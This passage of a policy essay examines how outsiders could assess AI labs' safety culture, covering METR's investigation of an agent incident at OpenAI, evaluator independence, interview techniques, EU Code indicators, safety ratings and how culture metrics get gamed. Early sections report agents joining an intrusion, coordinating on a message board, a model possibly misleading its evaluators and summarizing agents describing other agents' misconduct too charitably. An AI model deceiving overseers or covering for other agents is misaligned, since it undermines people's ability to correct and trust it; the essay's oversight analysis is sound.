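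The evaluators also questioned nine researchers in some depth, mostly about the agents and how OpenAI had assembled the data. They described the researchers as forthcoming. The evaluators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, and they couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too.

The three evaluators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the evaluators took some time to catch, and often described other agents' misconduct too charitably. The evaluators said they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. Anyone who uses a lab's model to summarize messages from the lab's staff faces the same problem, and should have people read a random sample of the messages in full.

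### Who could edit the report

OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It commented on three drafts, and the evaluators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100.

METR guarded against misleading cuts by stating at the top of its report that OpenAI had not removed anything important to the evaluators' conclusions without letting them describe the gap. If OpenAI had insisted on such a cut, METR could have left this statement out, and readers would have noticed.

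Some readers criticized *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* (2026) in the comments on LessWrong's copy. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the evaluators again. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents and has the legal power to demand evidence. Another reader thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow.

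The complaint about scope seems stronger than the one about editing. The redactions removed details from answers that the evaluators still stand by, while the agreed scope kept them from asking whether OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings well. But the two complaints are connected, because an evaluator who needs another invitation may hesitate to push for a wider scope.

METR admits to some of this pressure. It took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that worries about discouraging future invitations affected some of its choices in drafting and negotiating redactions.

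### The embedded evaluators promised in September

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a lab's staff, systems or records. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

By December, outsiders could verify little about either promise. OpenAI does not appear to have published the full scope or duration of the pilot with METR and Redwood that it announced in October, or any permanent arrangement. Anthropic does not appear to have published an evaluator's contract or comparable terms. Neither company seems to have said whether safety culture is in scope, and an evaluator could test models inside a lab for a year without asking how its managers respond to bad news.

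Both labs had worked with METR before. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside the companies. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but according to METR (2026) they "had no editorial control". Because four competitors have accepted the same outside assessor, a joint culture assessment is more realistic.

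The table compares the terms at OpenAI in the summer with what a culture assessment would need. The right-hand column is a proposal.

| Term | Hugging Face investigation | Culture assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about the models' behavior | What staff knew, who could stop the work, and what they decided |
| Duration | Six days | At least one launch, from the test plan to the decision |
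| People | Nine researchers, at the evaluators' request | A random sample from the full staff list, plus everyone involved in selected decisions |
| Records | Data that OpenAI extracted and supplied | Direct access to incident channels and launch files |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public | The lab can remove technical secrets and personal details, and a third party settles disputes |
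| Money | No fee, free use of OpenAI's models | A fixed fee from a fund that the lab doesn't control |

### The IAEA and Dutch central bank methods

Two established methods focus mainly on culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers independent safety culture assessments to nuclear plants. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began supervising behavior and culture at financial firms after the 2008 financial crisis, because boardroom failures can ruin a bank whose accounts still look healthy.

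| Step | IAEA | Dutch central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The host country requests a visit | Supervisors choose a firm where they suspect a risk |
| Team | Nuclear specialists and experts on culture and behavior | Financial supervisors and organizational psychologists |
| Evidence | A survey, documents, interviews, focus groups and observation across the plant | Board papers, questionnaires, interviews with directors and senior staff, and observation of board meetings |
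| Analysis | The team analyzes each kind of evidence separately, then compares the themes | Supervisors look for behavior that recurs across the sources, then for the group dynamics and beliefs behind it |
| Judgment | The team first describes the culture, then compares it with the IAEA's standards | Supervisors judge whether the behavior puts the firm at risk |
| Afterwards | The plant receives the findings and plans improvements | Supervisors discuss the findings with the board, press for changes and check on them later |

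The IAEA analyzes each source separately so that an early impression from one doesn't affect how the team interprets the next. Suppose 85% of survey respondents at an AI lab say they could delay a launch, and people in focus groups agree. But the launch files show no delays in 12 launches, and observers notice that meetings begin with the date already fixed. Someone who read the survey first might conclude that the 12 launches went well. If four people had each analyzed one source, the team would have to explain why the survey and focus groups look better than the files and meetings. One explanation might be that staff have the right to ask for a delay but never use it.

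Dutch supervisors concentrate on senior leaders. They observe board meetings without taking part, watching who speaks, who challenges the chief executive, and what happens after a challenge, such as whether the chair asks for more detail or moves to the next item. Minutes usually record the decision but not the awkward silence before it. Because the supervisors start from a suspected risk, they can finish sooner than a team that studies a whole plant, but they may also see what they expected to see.

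An AI lab would benefit from combining the Dutch method with one that reaches staff below the boardroom. The Dutch method suits the few executives who approve launches, but it could easily miss the engineers and on-call staff who deal with most of the early warnings. The largest difference between banks and AI labs is legal. Dutch supervisors can require a bank to cooperate, and the bank can't replace them with a friendlier supervisor. The think tank IAPS argues in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that existing state laws are unlikely to compel answers about the intrusion, so the public depends on what OpenAI volunteers.

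### Four techniques for an AI lab

An evaluator who sits in on a launch decision should see the papers beforehand and note how long people spend discussing unfinished tests, who raises them, and whether anyone asks what result would stop the launch. The real decision may already have been made in a smaller conversation. To check, the evaluator can ask each participant just before the meeting to write down privately how likely the launch is to go ahead on schedule. If everyone writes "99%" while important test results are still missing, the meeting is probably a formality.

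An evaluator can follow one concern from the first message to the outcome. At OpenAI, the evaluator could start with the team that noticed the agents' message board in late May and ask whom it told and in what words. The evaluator would then ask each recipient what they understood, find out whether the responders who let the run continue on June 27 had seen the warning, and trace the warning through to the decision to restart evaluations on July 7. To limit hindsight bias, the evaluator should write down what each person knew at the time before discussing what happened later.

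A famous case shows little about how a lab treats ordinary concerns, so the evaluator should also trace a random sample of them. Even if the lab answered all 30 concerns in a sample, the true share that go unanswered could still be almost 10%.

Engineers usually discuss problems in incident chat channels while they are still confused about them, long before anyone writes a formal report. An evaluator can read several randomly chosen weeks of these channels in full and count how many reported problems got a reply, how many people took the problem seriously, and how often someone senior closed the discussion. Keyword searches are quicker but miss problems that nobody had a name for yet. Staff may also move sensitive conversations to phone calls or private apps, so few messages in a channel don't necessarily mean there were few problems.

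An evaluator can study a launch decision by interviewing the launch lead, a tester, a safety researcher and the approving executive separately, then comparing their accounts of when each learned of a bad result and who could have stopped the launch. Small differences are normal, and four accounts in the same words may mean that people have rehearsed. It is more serious if the executive believes the tester could have stopped the launch but the tester doesn't believe so.

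Incident investigators could use the same four techniques. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that labs log their incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the lab's investigation. The proposal focuses on what drove the models' behavior. With these techniques, investigators could also examine the decisions of the people in charge of the models.

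### A short interview guide

The guide below is an untested example for a 45-minute interview about one recent launch or incident. The evaluator chooses the interviewees and meets each one alone, away from the office. Questions about events come first, because people who start by saying that safety is the top priority may then feel obliged to describe events in a way that fits.

1. **"Take me through it from the day you became involved."** Let the person talk without interruption, and note which dates and names they mention unprompted.
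2. **"What worried you most at the time, and whom did you tell?"** Ask to see the message if there is one.
3. **"What happened to that message?"** An answer of "I don't know" is useful, because it means nobody reported back.
4. **"Who could have stopped the work? When did that person last stop something?"** Compare the answers across interviews.
5. **"Was there anything you thought about raising and didn't?"** Ask what they expected to happen if they did. Don't ask for names.
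6. **"If you'd had two more weeks, what would you have tested?"** People who would never say that a launch was rushed will often answer this in detail.
7. **"How would your manager tell this story?"** Large differences suggest where to look next.
8. **"Who would disagree with you about this?"** Interview that person too.

Two people should code the notes independently, without having seen the survey results. Thirty interviews with randomly chosen employees are enough to detect fairly common problems, provided that employees are willing to talk about them. If one employee in ten has had a safety concern ignored, the chance of interviewing at least one of them is about 96%, compared with 61% for nine interviews.

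Staff may not be willing to speak openly to an outside evaluator, especially since OpenAI's disputed dismissal of METR's main contact at the company. The lab should extend the survey's legal waiver to interviews, and specify what staff may discuss with the evaluator and which app they may use. It should also agree not to ask the evaluator who said what.

### Observation, dependence and secrecy

People behave differently when someone is watching. An executive who normally spends two minutes on a safety report may spend 15 with an evaluator in the room. Longer stays help, because a busy team can't keep up its best behavior for months. The evaluator can also compare the meetings they attended with recordings or chat logs from before they arrived. If the time spent discussing unfinished tests doubled in the week the evaluator arrived, the evaluator should give more weight to the older records.

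Short visits also miss routine events. If a lab holds one launch decision meeting every six weeks, three two-day visits at random times have a one in seven chance of including one. A continuous 12-week stay would include two. The evaluator should also be free to visit unannounced on ordinary workdays, when the on-call engineer is tired and no senior staff are around.

An evaluator who stays for a year will make friends, start to share the staff's assumptions, and perhaps hope for a job. The NRC stations inspectors full-time at every nuclear plant and limits how long they can stay at one site, partly for this reason. AI evaluators could rotate every year or so, overlapping for a few weeks so the newcomer can learn the systems. A lab should also have to wait before hiring anyone who has assessed it.

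Dependence on the lab is harder to fix than familiarity. An evaluator that refuses a fee, as METR did, removes one conflict of interest but still needs the lab to invite it back. A contract could guarantee access for two years and let the lab end it early only if an arbitrator confirms a stated breach. If several labs paid the evaluator through a shared fund, no single lab could cut off its income, although it would still depend on the industry. Both measures work only if labs agree to them, and a lab with a poor safety culture has the most reason to refuse.

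Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a culture assessment than to a study of model behavior. Readers don't need to know how a lab trained its model to learn that managers left a third of safety concerns unanswered. Before the first visit, the lab and the evaluator could agree on a short list of results that the evaluator will publish whatever they turn out to be, such as the number of concerns traced, the number answered, and the number of launch meetings in which someone asked for more testing time. The evaluator could give the full report to the board's safety committee and publish the agreed results with a count of the findings the lab removed.

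## The EU Code of Practice and public safety ratings: how culture metrics are gamed

Regulators, investors and journalists mostly see a lab's documents and a few published numbers, and a lab that knows which of these they look at can improve them without becoming any safer. The EU has already listed some indicators of safety culture, and outside groups grade labs partly on their culture, so labs are under pressure to look good even though they publish almost no data about it.

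### Seven indicators in the EU Code

Measure 8.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" around systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It gives seven example indicators of such a culture. The second column below lists what a lab might show a regulator for each.

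| Indicator in the Code | What a lab could show | What that would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the lab's safety framework to staff | A company-wide email | Whether leaders follow the framework when it would delay a launch |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | A written procedure for dissent | Whether anyone has used it |
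| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines | The effect of employees' shares |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Survey results | The views of people who did not respond |
| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the lab acts on reports appropriately | Numbers of reports and outcomes | Concerns that nobody reported |
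| The lab tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | A dated notice | Whether workers believe the policy |
| The lab does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks | No proven cases | Dismissals whose reason is in dispute |

The last indicator covers only information given to "competent authorities". Like California's SB 53, it would probably not cover an employee's conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

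None of the seven indicators in Measure 8.3 is compulsory. In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, but Measure 8.3 calls them "examples" and joins them with "and/or". A signatory could therefore skip the anonymous survey and still argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture in other ways. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, is much firmer. It describes the committees and executives a lab should have, and presumes that a lab with all of them complies.

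Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 8.3, and Meta refused to sign.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. Signatories must record the processes and key decisions in their risk management and show these records to the Commission's AI Office on request, so the AI Office could ask for a lab's survey results or its log of staff reports.

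The public has no such right. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. No signatory appears to have published results from the kind of survey that Measure 8.3 describes, though the AI Office may have seen some in private.

### Scoring culture from documents

Outsiders lack survey results, so they have scored culture from what companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%.

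One criterion was risk culture, on which eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. xAI received 50%, and the study quotes its commitment to possibly survey employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI". Such a survey could help a company prepare for new risks, but it would not show whether an engineer feels able to delay a launch. Anthropic also received 50%, and the quoted evidence is mandatory security training. Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for practices including regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk.

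Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They graded commitments rather than practice, and they warn that public grading may encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third.

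A company could quickly raise its score by adding two sentences to its framework. Frameworks are still worth grading, because others can hold a company to its written promises. But a risk culture score based entirely on a framework should be labeled as a score for what the company promises.

### The FLI AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), uses more kinds of evidence. FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected material on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. (The index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.) xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral had signed the EU Code and came last, while Meta, which had refused to sign,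 came fourth.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers accused four leading companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier promises to pause development.

One of the index's 37 indicators covers reporting culture. Its description of best practice includes at least one anonymized survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The evidence FLI gave its reviewers on this indicator includes no such survey from any of the nine companies and consists mainly of press reports about dismissals, lawsuits and non-disparagement agreements.

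FLI's 70% threshold is usefully clear, but it is lower than the Baker Panel's 80% and has no minimum response rate. A lab can also repeat a survey until it passes. If 68% of staff really agree, a survey of 200 randomly chosen employees has about a 30% chance of showing at least 70% agreement. A lab that ran four such surveys and published the best would have about a 76% chance. FLI could prevent this by counting only surveys that a lab announced in advance.

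The same description treats a lack of public leaks as a good sign, because it may mean that the company deals with problems internally. But employees also leak less when they are afraid. After OpenAI's leak inquiry and the dismissals that followed, fewer leaks from the company would be hard to interpret as evidence of a better culture.

FLI also scored the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points derived from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google has not published a full policy, so its score relied on its answers to FLI's questionnaire. Meta's score was not much lower than the others, although the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers criticized Meta for this contrast.

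All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking retaliation, appeals and the satisfaction of people who reported. FLI gave zero wherever it had no information, so some companies may track these things privately.

Companies in other industries also find it easier to open a reporting channel than to respond to reports. Of the organizations benchmarked in *The Lowlights Report* (2026), from the French business school EDHEC, 82% accepted anonymous reports, but only 60% said they always acknowledged receiving one.

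FLI acknowledges that its reliance on documents may undervalue safety culture and that it can't verify what companies tell it. Its grades also depend partly on companies' policy positions. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which FLI organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could have an excellent safety culture and still disagree with the statement. For readers interested in culture, the evidence for the reporting indicator is therefore much more useful than the overall grade.

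### Counting safety staff

Headcounts are open to dispute, as grades are. A count published in March 2026 put the number of safety staff across four labs at 373, and three of the labs disputed it.

A lab can increase its published number of safety staff without hiring anyone, by broadening the definition. Suppose a lab has 80 people who study how to control its models, 90 who protect its computers and 150 who deal with harmful content from users. It has 80 safety staff on a narrow definition and 320, four times as many, on a broad one. All of this work is useful, but only some of it bears on whether an agent can escape from a test.

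Headcounts also don't measure authority. Texas Tech's safety office couldn't close a laboratory, so doubling its staff would probably have doubled the number of ignored violations. Measure 8.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum for any of them. An assessor could ask for the share of computing power that safety teams requested and received. That figure is harder to inflate than a headcount, which a developer can raise by changing job titles.

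### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once a government relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is now known as Goodhart's law.

A good safety culture is only one possible cause of a good survey score. Where managers listen to bad news, staff tend to say in surveys that they feel safe to speak. If nobody cares about the score, a change in it is likely to reflect a change in how managers behave. But an executive who needs the score to rise by March can tell staff in one meeting that a poor result would embarrass the company, which is faster than changing how hundreds of managers behave. Either approach can raise the score, so a rise no longer shows whether managers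 have changed.

Workplace injuries are a well-studied example. In 1999, Glenn Pransky and colleagues published a survey of 98 industrial workers. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said one had made them miss work or limited what they could do. The researchers concluded that the company's safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting. Workers also mentioned fear of reprisals and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. The study had no comparison group without incentives, so it can't show how much of the gap the incentives caused.

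Heart surgery in New York is an example of scores that improved after publication. Around 1990, the state began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell more because hospitals recorded patients as sicker, which made the same number of deaths look better. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years.

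Some of those patients may have been sicker, and hospitals may have overlooked lung disease until it affected their ratings. Fewer patients also died, so the program may well have saved lives. Publishing ratings can improve both care and record-keeping, and a rating that includes only the adjusted figure will exaggerate the improvement in care.

AI labs could do something similar with incident rates. A lab with 12 incidents in 6 million hours of agent activity has a rate of two per million hours. If it also counts 6 million hours in which its agents were idle, the rate falls to one. Outsiders should ask for the number of incidents and the number of hours as well as the rate.

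### The cheapest way to improve each number

The table lists the easiest way to raise the score on each type of measure without improving safety. The methods are hypothetical, and no lab is known to have used them on a culture measure.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Survey score | Tell staff beforehand how much a bad result would hurt the company | Questions that staff have not seen before |
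| Gap between managers' and staff's answers | Brief both groups on the official procedure just before the survey | Records of what happened in a random sample of experiments |
| Use of reporting channels | Send complaints about pay and office equipment through the same channel | An outsider who sorts a sample of reports by subject |
| Number of incidents or near misses | Stop searching old transcripts | Planted tests, and a record of what the lab searched |
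| Overdue safety fixes | Extend the deadlines | The original deadlines |
| Share of planned evaluations completed | Plan fewer evaluations | A comparison with the plan for the previous launch |
| Time to escalation | Copy an executive on every alert automatically | Asking the executive what a recent alert meant |
| Share of concerns that got an answer | Send everyone a polite standard reply | Reviewers who judge the answers without knowing who wrote them |
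| Number of safety staff | Rename existing jobs | Job descriptions from before the change |
| Score for written policies | Add a paragraph to the policy | Evidence that someone has used it |

Few of these methods require anyone to lie. A manager can reduce the number of overdue fixes from 20 to 5 by extending 15 deadlines, and may have a defensible reason for each extension. Auditors who look only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

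The number of reports is especially easy to misread because outsiders don't know what number is normal. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing and Compliance in Europe* (2026) gives 1.86 internal reports per 100 employees in North America and 0.85 in continental Europe. A lab with 5,000 employees would receive 93 reports at the North American rate and about 43 at the European rate. The figures come from a company that sells reporting systems. They also cover every kind of complaint, so a lab could match the North American rate without receiving any reports about a model.

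### Testing the defenses

Confidential reporting to a regulator removes the temptation to impress customers and investors, but not the temptation to impress the regulator. The EU's AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, but it is part of the European Commission, which can fine the company. The FAA, which can penalize pilots, had the same problem before NASA began receiving their reports. An AI regulator could likewise let a separate body hold the survey answers and near-miss reports. The regulator would then see only the combined results unless it opened an investigation.

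**Audits of raw records** are good at catching extended deadlines, renamed jobs and fixes that staff marked as finished without completing them. They also take little labor. If a lab falsely marked ten of 200 fixes as finished, an auditor who tested 50 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The auditor has to see the edit history and choose the sample, because a lab will pick good fixes. Audits are much worse at catching anything that people stopped recording.

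**Rotating survey items** makes it harder to coach staff. The host can repeat some questions every time and draw the rest from a pool that the lab hasn't seen. Suppose favorable answers to the familiar questions rise from 70% to 85% in a year, while those to unseen questions on the same subjects rise from 70% to 72%. Coaching then probably explains most of the apparent improvement. With 300 respondents each time, the 13-point difference between the two increases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 23 points. But new questions need testing too, and a difference may only mean that some were harder to agree with.

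**Planted tests** are the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, since somebody has to notice the anomaly and report it. But a manager who knows that a test is coming can ask the team to be more alert that week. To detect this, an outside designer could tell one executive about half of the tests and tell nobody at the lab about the other half, except a security contact who can prevent harm. If staff catch 90% of the tests the executive knew about and 50% of the others, someone is probably passing on warnings. Labs would have to run the tests often for this comparison to be reliable.

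Not tying pay to culture scores removes the most obvious reason to manipulate them, but it may also remove a reason to care, as may have happened at Texas City when BP changed its bonus formula. A lab could instead reward actions that are hard to fake, such as finishing a repair that an outsider has tested, and leave survey scores and report counts out of its bonus formula.

A lab can't fully separate a public culture score from pay, even if it offers no bonus for culture, because managers who own shares lose money if a bad score lowers the share price. For Anthropic, and for OpenAI if it lists in 2027, this is a good reason not to publish a single headline number.

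Audits and planted tests seem the most useful of the five, because both check what happened without relying on anyone's opinion of the company. The other three mainly help ensure that staff are honest when they provide information no one else can.

### Public accountability and candor

If employees know that a newspaper will print their team's score, loyal ones may answer too favorably and unhappy ones may exaggerate problems. A lab that keeps its culture data private may get more honest answers, but nobody outside can tell whether it acts on them unless someone leaks the results, as happened at the FAA.

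A lab could publish facts about the process, such as who ran the survey, what it asked, how many people responded and whether the board saw the results, without making anyone less candid. It could also publish how many concerns went unanswered for more than 30 days, since this number comes from records rather than survey answers. Team scores and written comments should stay with the outside host. A regulator could see lab-wide results, including those from earlier years, so that the lab can't show only its best year.

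Under this arrangement, the public couldn't rank labs by how safe their employees feel. This is a loss, but a smaller one than it seems, because nobody has shown that such a ranking would predict which lab is more dangerous. Publishing the ranking would also encourage manipulation of the survey before researchers could validate it.

The case for publishing incidents is stronger when they affected outsiders. People whose systems an agent broke into have a right to know, even if disclosure makes the lab's statistics look worse. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make such reports less risky for labs.

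### Audits in Illinois and the threat of preemption

Illinois SB 315 requires audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also has whistleblower provisions like those in California's SB 53, including monthly updates to people who report concerns internally. These updates would be a good starting point for an auditor because they are dated and go to someone outside the management team.

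The audits' value will depend on whether they cover more than procedure. Stelling and colleagues describe a precedent in a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that a lab held its safety meeting, but not whether anyone there was free to object.

Compliance audits can also reward vague promises. A lab whose framework commits it to survey all staff every June fails the audit if it misses a year, while a lab that says it "may" survey staff passes even if it never does. California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives company lawyers a similar reason to prefer "may". Legislators could avoid this by specifying a few records that every lab must keep, such as the original deadline for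 each safety fix and the date someone answered each concern.

Federal law may override the Illinois audits before they begin. Proposals to preempt state AI laws were still under discussion in Washington in late 2026. If the three-year override in the House's June draft covered audits and took effect in early 2027, it would block roughly the first two years of Illinois audits.

The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI and Meta backed federal preemption in 2025, and that a trade association whose members include Google and Meta opposed Illinois's SB 315. Their argument that conflicting state rules are wasteful has some merit. One national audit with common definitions would measure culture better than several state audits that count incidents differently. But a law that removed state audits without creating a national one would leave outsiders with only the companies' own documents,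 which are the easiest evidence for them to improve.
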